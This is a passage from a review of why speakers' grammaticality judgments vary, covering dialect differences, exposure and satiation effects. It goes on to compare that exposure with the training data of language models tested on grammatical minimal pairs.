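The best-studied case of a stable difference concerns meaning. In 2007 Chung-hye Han, Jeffrey Lidz and Julien Musolino asked Korean speakers about sentences like "Cookie Monster didn't eat every cookie". If he ate two of three cookies, some speakers call the sentence true, while others call it false because for them it means that he ate none.

Participants watched a short video of a scene with toys, listened to a puppet describe it, and said whether the description was true. Like an acceptability judgment task, this truth judgment task relies on speakers' intuitions to find out what their grammar allows. The 160 participants, 20 in each of eight conditions, each judged four test sentences.

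When Cookie Monster had eaten nothing, people accepted the sentence 98% of the time. When he had eaten two of the three, they accepted it 37% of the time with one Korean form of negation and 46% with the other. Most people accepted nearly all such sentences or rejected nearly all of them, so these averages don't mean that everybody was unsure. General leniency or strictness doesn't explain the split, since few people accepted the sentence when "every" belonged to the subject, as in "Every horse didn't jump over the fence", and two of three horses had jumped (4% and 19%).

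Han, Lidz and Musolino attribute the split to the position of the verb. In some speakers' grammars, the verb moves to a higher position in the sentence structure, and Korean negation moves with it because it is attached to the verb. Negation then applies to "every cookie", and the sentence means that not every cookie was eaten. If the verb stays low, negation doesn't apply to "every cookie", and the sentence means that no cookie was eaten. Korean verbs come at the end of the sentence whether or not they move, so children rarely hear anything that would reveal the movement. The researchers propose that each child settles on one of the two grammars at random.

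*Grammar Selection in the Absence of Evidence* (2013) tested this idea further. If the idea is right, a person should give the same answers for both forms of negation, and give the same answers again when asked later. Children should also be no more likely to share their parents' grammar than anyone else's.

For the retest, 31 adults judged one set of scenes in March, and 26 of them judged another set in April. The delay mattered because, in the 2007 study, a person's first answer might have influenced the next three. Average acceptance changed by 3 percentage points for one form of negation and 1 point for the other. As with sentences A and B, people switching in opposite directions could produce an average change near zero, so the spread of individual changes is more informative. The published standard errors imply that these changes had a standard deviation of about 0.3, where 0.25 is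 one changed answer in four. The standard deviation would have been about 0.6 if everyone had picked a reading afresh each month at the same overall rate, so most people evidently kept their reading.

The last experiment compared 22 children, aged four to five and a half, with the mothers of 21 of them. Both groups accepted the sentences between 38% and 48% of the time, and again most individuals accepted or rejected nearly all of them. Answers for one form of negation accounted for 96% of the variation in answers for the other among the children, and 67% among the mothers. But a mother's answers did not help to predict her child's (slope = −0.01, p = 0.96). With only 21 pairs, a true correlation as high as 0.4 could have gone undetected, so the result rules out a close resemblance but not a weak one.

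The acceptance rate in the March and April sessions fits the theory badly. People accepted the sentences 73–81% of the time, far more often than in the other two experiments. *Grammar Selection in the Absence of Evidence* attributes this to who happened to take part. But if Korean speakers divide about evenly, the chance of getting so many who accept the sentence in a sample of 31 is only about 1 in 600. The recruitment or the procedure probably made a difference. For instance, the new sentences included an extra phrase such as "in the store", and each person saw both kinds of scene. Some people's answers may therefore depend on the test, and part of the stability may come from repeating the same test. Kim (2017), in a master's thesis on the split, presents the two grammars as one hypothesis about it. The evidence that speakers differ consistently over time is stronger than the evidence about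 why they differ.

A speaker can also change their mind about a sentence without making an error. *Inter- vs. Intra-Speaker Variation in Mixed Heritage Syntax* (Cognola, Baronchelli and Molinari, 2019) examines Mòcheno, a minority language of northern Italy related to German. Some of its speakers alternate between German and Italian word orders and others don't, depending mainly on where they live. A speaker who has both orders could prefer one today and the other tomorrow.

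### What dialects do to a label

Differences between dialects are easier to establish, because whole communities share them. In western Pennsylvania and parts of Scotland many people say "The car needs washed", and in the American South some say "I might could go". Most other English speakers would reject both sentences.

African American English differs from standard American English in many more ways. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) gives the examples "They be waking up too early", which describes something that happens regularly, and "She tall". In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) add "He been ate", meaning that he ate a long time ago, and "Can't nobody hear you", meaning that nobody can hear you. They put the number of speakers at nearly 33 million.

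The dialect has its own limits on what is grammatical. Its speakers can leave out "is" and "are", as in "We better than before", roughly where standard English would allow a contraction. But speakers who checked sentences for Ziems and colleagues rejected the omission in "I like Bill's new wine, but Max's old even better". Someone who accepts "She tall" and someone who rejects it can therefore both be reporting their own grammar correctly.

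A single yes-or-no label for "English" can't record a difference between dialects. Suppose a tenth of speakers use a dialect in which a sentence is fine, and everyone else rejects it. A randomly chosen panel of five, deciding by majority, would label it acceptable less than 1% of the time. Asking 500 people would make the "unacceptable" label even more likely, though it would still be wrong for that dialect. If half of all speakers accept the sentence, a second panel of five would reverse the first panel's label half the time. The average rating across speakers would then be near the middle of the scale, though perhaps no speaker would rate it there.

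### Has anyone relabelled CoLA for another dialect?

Apparently nobody has, though *VALUE* comes closest. Ziems and colleagues wrote rules that convert sentences from the GLUE tests, including CoLA, into African American English. They also swapped in words and spellings from the dialect, which affected 51% of the CoLA sentences. Changes to verb endings affected 17%.

After training on standard CoLA, RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, scored an MCC of 0.563 on the original sentences and 0.556 on the same sentences converted to African American English. The converted sentences kept their old labels, so the similar scores don't show that the model judges the dialect almost as well as standard English. If CoLA marks a sentence as unacceptable only because a verb lacks its "-s", the sentence may be acceptable in the dialect, but a model that classifies it as acceptable is marked wrong.

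For the other GLUE tasks, speakers of the dialect confirmed or rewrote some of the converted sentences to make a more trustworthy test set. Ziems and colleagues left out CoLA because it wasn't clear how to translate a deliberately ungrammatical standard sentence into an ungrammatical sentence of African American English. That is a good reason not to translate CoLA, but speakers could still judge its existing sentences as they stand, which would give each sentence one label per dialect. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) extends the conversion rules to 50 English dialects, but its experiments cover question answering, translation and turning sentences into formal queries, not acceptability.

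Collecting such labels would require carefully designed questions. Ziems and colleagues designed their survey with the help of volunteers from Atlanta, all speakers of African American English. The volunteers disagreed considerably at first, but discussion showed that they differed less in their grammar than in what they thought people could say in a given social setting. The survey therefore asked about the two separately, with a scale from "not very cool" to "cool" for the social question. The volunteers also objected to the word "acceptability", which reminded them of a long history of people calling their dialect incorrect. The final version instead asked whether the words and their order "make sense".

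Three speakers then judged each of 2,556 converted sentences. Depending on the construction, a majority accepted 91–98% of the changes, and all three accepted 58–85%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was only 0.26. Alpha can be low even when speakers usually agree, because chance agreement is high when nearly every answer is yes. If nine answers in ten were yes, an alpha of 0.26 would mean that two speakers gave the same answer about 87% of the time. Each speaker judged a sentence only once, so the disagreements in the other 13% could be slips, different ideas of what makes sense, or differences in grammar within Atlanta.

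## How does a person's exposure to language change what they accept?

Exposure mostly changes how people judge sentences that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. When people rate hundreds of sentences in one session, their ratings of these sentences rise by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects of lifetime exposure are harder to establish. Adults who read more understand complicated sentences better, but most of this research tested comprehension, and the little evidence on judgments suggests only a slight difference.

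### Sentences that some adults misunderstand

*Different speakers, different grammars* (Dąbrowska, 2012) reviews experiments that contradict many linguists' belief that all native speakers learn essentially the same grammar, usually by about the age of five. In one experiment, Street and Dąbrowska (2010) compared 19 postgraduate students with 31 adults who had at most 11 years of schooling and worked as packers, shelf stackers, assemblers or clerks. Participants heard a sentence and chose which of two pictures it described. For "Every bowl has a fish in it", both pictures showed three bowls with a fish in each. The correct picture also showed a spare fish, while the other also showed an empty bowl.

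| Sentence type | Occurrences in the British National Corpus | Less educated adults, correct | Postgraduates, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy kissed the girl. | over 120,000 | 97% | 100% |
| The girl was kissed by the boy. | 5,675 | 88% | 100% |
| Every fish is in a bowl. | 8 | 78% | 100% |
| Every bowl has a fish in it. | 0 | 43% | 100% |

The less educated adults did worse on the rarer types, and on the rarest they did no better than guessing. Dąbrowska concludes that people know a construction better the more often they have met it. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the postgraduates made no mistakes on a sentence type that never occurs in the 100-million-word corpus. Reading doesn't explain it either, since "every" is, if anything, more common in speech than in writing.

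An experiment from 2006 also shows that the amount of exposure isn't the only factor. Dąbrowska and Street asked people to say who did what to whom in implausible passives such as "The dog was bitten by the man". Native speakers with no more than secondary schooling performed at chance. Non-native speakers without a degree made almost no mistakes, although they had presumably heard far less English. Dąbrowska suggests that language lessons may have taught them to attend to the form of a sentence. However, each group had only ten people, and some of the native speakers may have assumed that the sentence was a mistake and answered with the more likely event.

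### Attention, memory or knowledge?

Inattention and inexperience with tests are unlikely to explain the low scores, because the same people got 97% of active sentences right. Limited memory is a more serious possibility for long sentences such as "Paul noticed that the fact that the room was tidy surprised Shona", but poor memory for these sentences was probably a result of weak grasp of the construction, not its cause. In 2001 Chipere gave 18-year-olds with poor school results one of two kinds of training on such sentences. Some practised repeating them, which improved their recall but not their comprehension. Others had the structure explained to them and practised with feedback. They then understood new examples almost perfectly and also remembered them better.

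Street and Dąbrowska ran a similar training experiment on shorter sentences. They tested 54 adults who were taking a basic-skills course and picked the 17 who got no more than four out of six right on passives and on both kinds of sentence with "every". Eight received a short explanation of passives and nine an explanation of "every", and both groups then practised with feedback. Each group improved clearly on the construction it had practised and not on the other, and the gains were still there twelve weeks later. Picking people with low scores doesn't explain why each group improved on only one construction. Such people usually do better on a second test because some were unlucky on the first, but that would have raised scores on both constructions.

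In *Explaining individual differences in linguistic proficiency*, Dąbrowska (2012) answers the 14 commentaries published with her review. One commentator, Serratrice, pointed out that the training combined explanation with exposure, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Dąbrowska agreed, and replied that the aim had only been to find out whether people would learn at all. The experiment therefore doesn't show that hearing more passives would have been enough without the explanation.

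Phillips objected that the tests measure how efficiently people interpret sentences rather than which sentences their grammar can represent. Reuland similarly proposed that low scorers know the rules but can't always apply them, and that training makes the rules more automatic. Dąbrowska answered that skills become automatic too slowly for this to happen in a five-minute session with six examples. She also complained that her critics hadn't said what evidence could count against the idea of shared competence.

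Her answer to Reuland is convincing, but quick learning doesn't show whether participants lacked the rule. A short explanation could teach someone a rule or show them which part of the sentence to attend to. Some participants said afterwards that they had been guessing before the training and had then suddenly understood, which suggests that they had lacked the rule. In a later experiment, Street and Dąbrowska timed 63 people on short passives and found that the more accurate ones were also faster. This counts against the idea that low scorers merely read too hastily.

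### How common are such gaps?

Comparing postgraduates with people who left school early exaggerates how much ordinary speakers differ. In *Experience, aptitude and individual differences in native language ultimate attainment*, Dąbrowska (2018) therefore tested 90 adults whose qualifications roughly matched those of the British population. They again chose between two pictures, this time for eight sentences per construction. They averaged 99% correct on four basic constructions, including simple active sentences.

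| Example | People at or below chance, of 90 |
|---|---|
| The girl was fed by the man. | 1 |
| The spoon in the cup is red. | 9 |
| It was the girl that the man fed. | 13 |
| The girl was the one that the man fed. | 14 |
| Every box has a pencil in it. | 36 |
| Every pencil is in a box. | 37 |

Many more people have trouble with "every" than with ordinary passives. The counts somewhat overstate how many people lack a construction, though. A person who guesses gets six or more out of eight right about one time in seven, so Dąbrowska counts a score of six as chance. Some people with that score probably knew the construction but slipped. With "every", a few people almost always chose the picture with the spare container, or almost always the one with the spare object. This gave eight people a perfect score on one type of sentence and almost none right on the other. They may not know the difference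 in meaning, or they may have used a strategy for the test. When 25 participants returned three to six months later, their grammar scores correlated at 0.81 with their first ones, so the differences between people were fairly stable.

Dąbrowska also measured how much each person had read, using a test that is common in research on reading. Participants see a list of 130 names and mark the ones they recognise as authors. Half of the names are invented or belong to people who are not authors, which penalises guessing. The table shows how much of the variation in test scores each factor explained after accounting for the others.

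| Factor | Grammar | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal intelligence | 12% | 11% |
| Ability to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language | 10% | 8% |
| Years of education | 5% | 6% |
| Reading | 3% | 26% |

This supports the objection that education reflects ability as well as exposure. Reading was by far the best predictor of vocabulary but contributed little to grammar. Dąbrowska argues that this is because the constructions in the test are so common that everyone has met them many times, whereas many of the words are rare. If she is right, reading should matter more for constructions that are rare outside books.

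### Does reading make the difference?

In *Language Analytic Ability, Print Exposure, Memory and Comprehension of Complex Syntax*, Winckel and Dąbrowska (2024) tested harder sentences on 79 British adults with an average of 15.5 years of education. The sentences stayed on the screen while participants answered questions about them, with no time limit.

| Example | Sentences fully understood |
|---|---|
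| Mr Peters showed her the baby pictures. | 86% |
| A child staring at a dog chasing a postman was afraid. | 85% |
| Linda complained that the fact that cycling … is forbidden annoys tourists. | 33% |
| James will be easy to persuade Walter to help. | 22% |

The last sentence means that it will be easy to persuade Walter to help James. Participants got credit for it only if they correctly answered three questions, each with two possible answers. Someone who guessed would get credit one time in eight, and the median participant did no better than that.

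Overall scores correlated at 0.58 with reading, compared with 0.27 in the 2018 study, as expected if reading matters more for rarer constructions. They correlated even more strongly, at 0.68, with the ability to spot words that play the same grammatical role in different sentences. People who were good at this also tended to read more (0.45). Holding that ability constant reduces the correlation between reading and comprehension to

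(0.58 − 0.68 × 0.45) / √[(1 − 0.68²)(1 − 0.45²)] ≈ 0.42

This is still substantial, but Winckel and Dąbrowska did not measure general intelligence, which may account for part of it. Inattention probably explains little of it, because scores on a separate attention test correlated with comprehension at only 0.11.

Winckel and Dąbrowska accept that a correlation can't show what causes what. Reading may provide practice with complex sentences, but people who find such sentences easy may also enjoy reading more. They think it very likely that each encourages the other. The best test would be to change how much people read. Wells and colleagues did this in 2009 by giving adults extra written sentences with object relatives, as in "the reporter that the senator attacked", over several weeks. The participants became faster at reading such sentences but not more accurate at understanding them, so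 the strongest evidence that exposure alone improves adults' grammar is a gain in reading speed.

Polish shows more clearly how writing could matter. Nouns in the dative case take one of a few endings, depending mainly on gender. In speech the dative mostly marks people, such as the recipient of something, while written Polish uses it with many other kinds of noun. Nouns for inanimate things make up 1.4% of datives in speech to a small child, 14% in speech between adults and 62% in writing. Dąbrowska gave 36 adults invented nouns and asked them to use each one in a sentence that required the dative. Their scores ranged from 29% to 100% and correlated at 0.72 with years of education. All of them used the endings correctly with real nouns, so the less educated participants knew the endings but didn't reliably extend them to new words.

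Exposure doesn't explain every difference of this kind. Another Polish ending, the masculine genitive, has no fully reliable rule, and young people from the same school class applied different rules to invented nouns. Like the Korean speakers who disagree about negation, they apparently learned different grammars from similar experience.

### From comprehension to acceptability

Roeper suggested in a commentary that education might change people's attitude to grammaticality judgments without changing their grammar. Dąbrowska replied that none of the studies in her review had used such judgments. That answers Roeper well, but it also means that the studies provide only indirect evidence about acceptability. Someone who takes "The girl was kissed by the boy" to mean that the girl kissed the boy will probably still find the sentence natural. The 40% of adults who have trouble with "Every box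 has a pencil in it" presumably don't reject it either.

Misunderstanding is more likely to affect judgments of sentences like the one about James and Walter. A reader who can't work out what such a sentence means will probably call it unacceptable. Winckel and Dąbrowska modelled the James and Walter sentence on examples from articles in *Linguistic Inquiry*, where linguists treated the structure as grammatical. A dataset that copied such an example would label it acceptable, even though most people, including well-educated ones, can't interpret it.

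There is little direct evidence on this question. Winckel and Dąbrowska cite a 2021 study by Favier and Huettig in which people who read more did slightly better on grammaticality judgment tasks. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Prela and colleagues in which native speakers gave the expected judgment 93% of the time, which leaves little room for differences between people. Larger differences might appear with sentences that are harder to judge.

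In *Variable competence*, a sympathetic commentary on Dąbrowska's review, Ellis goes further than she does by doubting that competence and performance are fundamentally different. Ellis argues that a speaker's knowledge changes slightly with every sentence they process. If so, a few dozen sentences might be enough to measurably change their judgments.

### Getting used to a sentence

Linguists who study one construction for a long time often find that its bad examples start to sound better. This effect is called satiation, a rise in a sentence type's acceptability after a speaker has met it several times. In 2000 the linguist William Snyder tested it by asking people for yes-or-no judgments on seven types of question that linguists consider unacceptable. For each type, he counted how many people accepted it more often in the second half of the test than in the first, and he found that two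 types improved. Snyder argued that sentences which improve must be bad for a different reason from those that don't, so satiation could help linguists classify them.

Later experiments did not give the same results. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* (Brown, Fanselow and colleagues) lists the outcomes, including those of Hiramatsu (2000), Francom (2009) and three experiments by Sprouse (2007).

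| Question | Snyder | Hiramatsu | Francom | Sprouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does John wonder whether Mary likes? | improved | improved | improved | – |
| Who does Mary believe the claim that John likes? | improved | – | – | – |
| What does John know that a bottle of fell on the floor? | – | improved | improved | – |
| Who does John want for Mary to meet? | – | improved | improved | – |
| Who does Mary think that likes John? | – | improved | – | – |
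| Who did John talk with Mary after seeing? | – | – | – | – |
| How many did John buy books? | – | – | – | – |

*A Meta-analysis of Syntactic Satiation in Extraction from Islands* (Lu, Frank and Degen, 2024) also reports mixed findings on which islands become more acceptable with repeated exposure, so it combines the past experiments statistically. Brown and colleagues suspected that many experiments would miss the effect because it is small and needs a lot of exposure. They also suspected that it depends on a sentence's initial acceptability rather than its structure.

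To test this, they had 48 German speakers rate 372 sentences each from 1 to 7, in six blocks of 62. About a third of the sentences contained questions with two question words. The others covered six levels of acceptability, with different kinds of fault at the same level. Another 48 people did the same in English, where one middling level included both "The striker must have fouled deliberately the goalkeeper" and "Hannah hates but Linda loves eating popcorn in the cinema". Every sentence type appeared equally often in each block, so a rise in ratings could not come from better examples appearing later.

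In English, ratings rose by 0.32 to 0.58 points after the first block for all four sentence types rated between 2.75 and 5.25. Ratings did not rise significantly for sentences near the top of the scale or for uninterpretable ones such as "The ink was for spilled". Most of the increase came early, and ratings levelled off well short of full acceptability.

The German results were less uniform than the paper's title suggests. Ratings rose by 0.31 to 0.59 points for four of the six middling types but didn't change significantly for the other two. In both languages, ratings also rose by about 0.4 points for a type below the middle range, which in English consisted of sentences like "Student must read much book for they become clever". Although the results don't show that all middling sentences rise equally, they do show that satiation isn't limited to a few special constructions, and that a rise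 in ratings is a poor guide to why a sentence was bad.

### Do people change their minds or their use of the scale?

*Sources of Discreteness and Gradience in Island Effects* (Chaves, 2022) reports the objection that satiation is only growing familiarity with the experiment. If participants are strict at first with sentences they are unsure about and relax as the session goes on, ratings for middling sentences of every kind would rise, while ratings for clearly good and clearly unacceptable ones would stay the same. Brown and colleagues found a pattern close to this, so their experiments can't rule out that explanation.

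An earlier experiment by Zervakis and Mazuka, which Brown and colleagues describe, addresses part of the objection by controlling for practice with the task. One group rated five blocks of 100 test sentences. A control group rated 400 other sentences and then one block of test sentences, so both groups had equal practice. The first group still gave higher ratings to nearly all the middling constructions, so practice alone can't explain the difference. But people who have just seen hundreds of odd sentences may find the next one less odd by comparison, without having become used to its structure.

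Lu, Lassiter and Degen, in *Syntactic satiation is driven by speaker-specific adaptation*, give a better argument that something about the language itself changes. They found that satiation for island sentences depends on who produces them. If participants had only become more lenient with the scale, the speaker should have made no difference. Listeners are known to adjust to particular speakers' habits, and Lu and colleagues propose that satiation is partly this kind of adjustment. This could also explain why the sentence about the clever student became more acceptable, since people get used to a learner's English too.

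Satiation may also be related to priming, in which meeting a structure makes the next sentence with that structure easier to process. Do and Kaiser (2017), in *The Relationship between Syntactic Satiation*, compared the two by varying the number of sentences between exposures. This spacing mattered for both kinds of island they tested, which suggests a short-lived effect. However, Chaves and Francis (2024), in *Long-term effects of repeated exposure to Subject Island constructions*, argue that people also adapt to at least one kind of island over a longer period. Both explanations may be right if most of the rise in acceptability fades quickly and a little remains.

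Whatever its cause, satiation is a bigger problem for ratings of single sentences than for contrasts. In the English experiment by Brown and colleagues, the rating of "The housekeeper forgot what who had dropped during the party" rose by more than half a point, while the rating of the version with "who had dropped what" did not rise significantly. The gap shrank, but people still clearly preferred the acceptable version. In a forced choice, they would probably have picked the same sentence at the end of the session as at the beginning.

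### Frequent verbs make better questions

People can't have heard every sentence they judge, but they have heard its words and many of its parts. Poliak, Chen and Gibson, in *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures*, examined how this affects questions such as:

- What did Mary say that Bill kicked?
- What did Mary murmur that Bill kicked?

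Most people prefer the question with "say". Some syntacticians explain this by positing a hidden noun after verbs like "murmur", which makes it harder for "what" to move to the front. Poliak and colleagues object that nothing else requires the hidden noun, and propose that people prefer "say" because "murmur that" is rarer than "say that".

Poliak and colleagues used a large corpus of American English to measure how often each of 48 verbs occurs and how often it comes with a clause that begins with "that". The two measures hardly correlate (0.14), so their effects can be separated. For instance, a verb can be rare but usually take such a clause. They then reanalysed judgments from 110 people in a 2022 experiment by Liu and colleagues, and collected new ones from 169 others. Participants marked each sentence "natural" or "unnatural", and saw every verb both in questions and in plain statements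 such as "Mary murmured that Bill kicked something".

In both sets of judgments, people accepted sentences more often when the verb was frequent and when it often took a "that" clause. Two further experiments with adjectives, as in "What was Mary glad that John bought?", gave similar results. The plain statements are the most informative part of the design, because if "murmur" blocked the movement of "what", it should harm questions much more than statements. In the 2022 data, rare verbs lowered the acceptability of both by about the same amount. In the new data, the effect of verb frequency did differ. Poliak and colleagues report that it was smaller for questions, but the coefficient they print would mean that it was larger, so either the number or the description seems to be wrong.

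These findings explain differences between verbs better than they explain why long-distance questions are worse than statements. With the verb held constant, turning a statement into a question reduced the odds of a "natural" judgment by a factor of about 15 in the 2022 data and 8 in the new data. Poliak and colleagues suggest that this is partly because questions are rarer than statements, but also mention the distance between "what" and "kicked" as a possible cause. They did not test questions out of "whether" clauses or the other islands in Snyder's experiment.

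It is also uncertain whether frequency is the cause. A corpus shows how often a typical speaker meets a verb, not how often each participant has met it. The same thing may also make people both avoid "murmur that" and find it less natural. For example, "murmur" draws attention to how someone spoke, so asking about a detail of what they said may sound odd. In 2023, Cuneo and Goldberg found that questions sound worse the more the sentence treats what they ask about as background. Poliak and colleagues say that the frequency and background accounts could both be true, or that one could explain the other away, and they leave the comparison to future research.

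### How much can exposure change a verdict?

If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, their estimates imply that when a verb is ten times as frequent, the odds of a "natural" verdict are 2.1 times as high in the 2022 data and 2.8 times as high in the new data. The corresponding change in the share of "natural" verdicts depends on how high that share was to begin with.

| "Natural" verdicts with the rarer verb | With a verb ten times as frequent |
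|---|---|
| 5% | 10–13% |
| 50% | 68–73% |
| 95% | 98% |

Satiation has a somewhat smaller effect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a half-point rise in a sentence's mean rating from the middle of the scale increases the share of people who rate it above the midpoint from 50% to 63%. That is enough to reverse a small panel's majority verdict on a sentence such as "Who does John wonder whether Mary likes?", but it would hardly affect the verdict on "How many did John buy books?"

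No comparable figure exists for a lifetime of reading. Researchers could get one by measuring how much people read and asking them to judge sentences of middling acceptability, especially sentences with constructions that are much more common in print than in speech.

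## How does a language model's exposure compare with a speaker's?

Large language models learn from far more text than any person hears or reads. Researchers can also train small models on about as much language as a person encounters and choose which text to include. These models still prefer the acceptable sentence in roughly four out of five minimal pairs. The kind of exposure is harder to match than the amount. A model's text comes from many people and doesn't correspond to any single speaker's experience, so it is unclear whether its judgments reflect those of an individual or a community.

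### How much text

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24–84 million by age 12, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Estimates for younger children vary. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives about 19 million words in the first four years, while Warstadt and colleagues cite 45 million for children in affluent families. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). At 7 million words a year, a person would need more than a million years to hear as much.

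Warstadt and colleagues limited the main part of each of their classifiers for CoLA to 100–200 million tokens of text. They considered this fair because it is within a factor of ten of what people encounter while learning a language, and much more text would give a network an advantage. The comparison was still uneven because the classifiers also learned from CoLA's labels, and children aren't given lists of sentences marked as unacceptable.

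BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, applies a similar limit. Participants train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a smaller track. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). About 56% of the competition's English text is transcribed speech (*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, 2025), so it is closer to a child's experience than web pages are. However, no child hears every conversation ten times, while the standard rules let a model go through the text ten times (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). A model in the larger track can therefore process up to a billion words.

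Models learn a good deal of grammar under these limits. The winners of the first round outscored Llama 2, a much larger model from Meta, on the competition's own tests. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that models trained on 50 million words got 81.7% of Dutch minimal pairs and 78.6% of Chinese ones right, compared with 50% for guessing.

Language models don't always generalise as children do. Children turn "The boy who is laughing can swim" into "Can the boy who is laughing swim?" and very rarely into "Is the boy who laughing can swim?", which moves the first auxiliary verb instead of the main one. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), models trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children preferred questions based on the order of the words rather than the structure of the sentence. The children in the comparison were three to five years old and had probably heard more words than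 the models, but perhaps only two or three times as many.

### Languages with more text

Models with no such limit see far more text in some languages than in others. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) tests agreement, as in "she walks" and "they walk", with minimal pairs in 101 languages. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) summarise its results for 42 models in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*. Accuracy correlated strongly with how common a language is in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and dropped sharply for languages with little text.

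A low score for a large model in Welsh or Wolof therefore shows mainly that it learned from little text in that language. Small models called Goldfish, each trained on one language, did significantly better than all the others in Faroese (99.6%), Welsh (99.4%) and Wolof (97.0%). The largest Llama 3 model in the test did best in Latin (92.1%) and Sanskrit (81.4%). So the share of a model's training text that is in a language seems to matter as well as the amount.

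Agreement is also one of the easier things to learn from text. Goldfish models average 95.8% on the benchmark across European languages, which is why *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls it fairly simple. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tested 14 models on words such as "ever", which need a negation or something similar nearby. The best predictor of a model's accuracy was whether counts of short word sequences were enough to pick the right sentence. More text gives better counts, so a model that becomes more accurate with more text hasn't necessarily gained more abstract knowledge of grammar.

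### Text from everybody

A model's training text also differs in kind from what a child hears. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, sentences averaged 4.5 tokens in the transcripts of conversations with children and 15.1 in the models' training text. Training text also mixes dialects and registers (kinds of language suited to a situation, such as news or conversation) in proportions that few people would encounter. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) applies an account by the linguist Salikoko Mufwene, in which a community has a broad pool of words and constructions, and each person develops an idiolect, an individual version of the language, from only the part they encounter.

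Suppose one writer in ten comes from a place where people say "The car needs washed". These writers use that form half the time and "needs to be washed" the other half, while everyone else always uses "needs to be washed". In the pooled text, the share of "needs washed" is 0.1 × 50% = 5%, although no writer uses it 5% of the time. A model's probabilities depend on context, so they may be closer to a writer's own usage when earlier words reveal where the writer comes from. But a test sentence presented alone gives no such clue.

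Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, measured the effect of pooling on a small scale. They trained a separate model for each of 16 children, using 100,000 words from transcripts of recordings made in the child's home. Every model predicted new speech from its own child's home better than speech from the other homes. The average advantage was 0.77 bits per word, or about 1.7 times the probability for words from the child's own home. Nearly all of this advantage came from words missing from a model's training text, such as names and household terms. On Zorro, a set of minimal pairs with simple vocabulary, the differences between models for different children were small compared with the differences between repeated runs for the same child.

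Feng and Frank then kept the total at 100,000 words but drew it from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children. With more children, the models predicted the children's pooled speech better, but their Zorro scores showed no clear trend. In a smaller follow-up with 250,000 words there were weak signs of a benefit for grammar. An earlier study, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, gives a similar picture with 20 English-speaking families. These are the scores of its GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network):

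| Training text | Tokens | Correct on Zorro |
|---|---|---|
| The largest family | 725,600 | 58.1% |
| A mixture of all 20 families | 734,234 | 56.6% |
| Everything from all 20 families | 2,841,873 | 67.1% |

The first two scores differ by less than scores from repeated runs of the same model, so quadrupling the text clearly mattered more than mixing the families. Guessing gives 50% on Zorro, and these models have learned so little grammar that their scores are weak evidence about which text is best for learning it. The scores therefore don't establish that pooling affects vocabulary but not grammar. Neither experiment was designed to compare dialects, where pooling should matter most for acceptability.

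### Changing what a model learns about the passive

*Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how exposure affects judgments. English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". Rarity alone can't explain this, because most people have probably never heard "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" either, and they accept it. Speakers must somehow learn which of the passives they haven't heard are impossible and which are only rare.

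Leong and Linzen first collected human ratings for 28 verbs in 140 pairs of active and passive sentences. They recruited 84 Americans through an online platform and excluded 24 who misjudged too many of the control sentences. Each person rated one sentence at a time on a slider from 0 to 100, and nobody rated both versions of a pair. Active sentences averaged 88.5 and passive ones 66.4. The difference, which Leong and Linzen call the passive drop, varied greatly between kinds of verb. It was 61.9 points for "last", "take" and "require" when used with lengths of time, and 8.9 for ordinary verbs such as "hit". It was 8.4 for "emit", "radiate" and two similar verbs, although linguists had reported that these verbs resist the passive.

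They then trained five models with GPT-2's architecture on 100 million words of web text, about as much language as a person encounters by adolescence. A model's passive drop is the difference between the log probabilities of the active and passive sentences. Averaged by verb, it had a correlation of 0.91 with the human drop. The correlation was only 0.68 for a simpler model that predicts each word from the two before it, so the rarity of sequences like "was lasted by" doesn't fully explain the match.

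The match was weaker for individual sentences, at 0.65, although the human ratings were consistent enough to allow 0.93. It was also much weaker on an older set of ratings for 475 verbs, at 0.42 by verb. Those ratings are noisier, but Leong and Linzen point out that noise doesn't explain the whole gap. The models had learned the pattern better for a few well-known exceptions than for English verbs in general.

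Leong and Linzen next changed the training text to find out what evidence the models had learned from. One hypothesis is that learners notice how often a verb occurs in the active and how seldom in the passive. In the original text, "drop" had 3,279 active uses and 1,146 passive ones, while "last" had 723 active uses and 4 passive ones. Leong and Linzen deleted all but 18 of the passives with "drop", along with a few active sentences, so that both verbs had about 181 active uses for each passive one. They did the same for other verbs, making 12 altered texts, and trained five new models on each.

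The altered verb's passive drop grew in all 12 cases, while the drop for other verbs didn't change significantly. But the altered verbs generally stayed much more acceptable in the passive than "last" or "cost". So the ratio of active to passive uses influences a model's judgment but doesn't fully determine it.

The other hypothesis is that verbs allow the passive if they describe changing or moving their object, as "drop" does and "last" doesn't. Leong and Linzen replaced "drop" with "last" in some active sentences, producing text like "The pilot … lasted it into the water", and removed an equal number of the original active sentences with "last". Similar changes made "cost" and "resemble" more acceptable in the passive, but "last" did not consistently improve. Even the larger of two versions of this change affected only 9% of the uses of "last", because most of them have no object.

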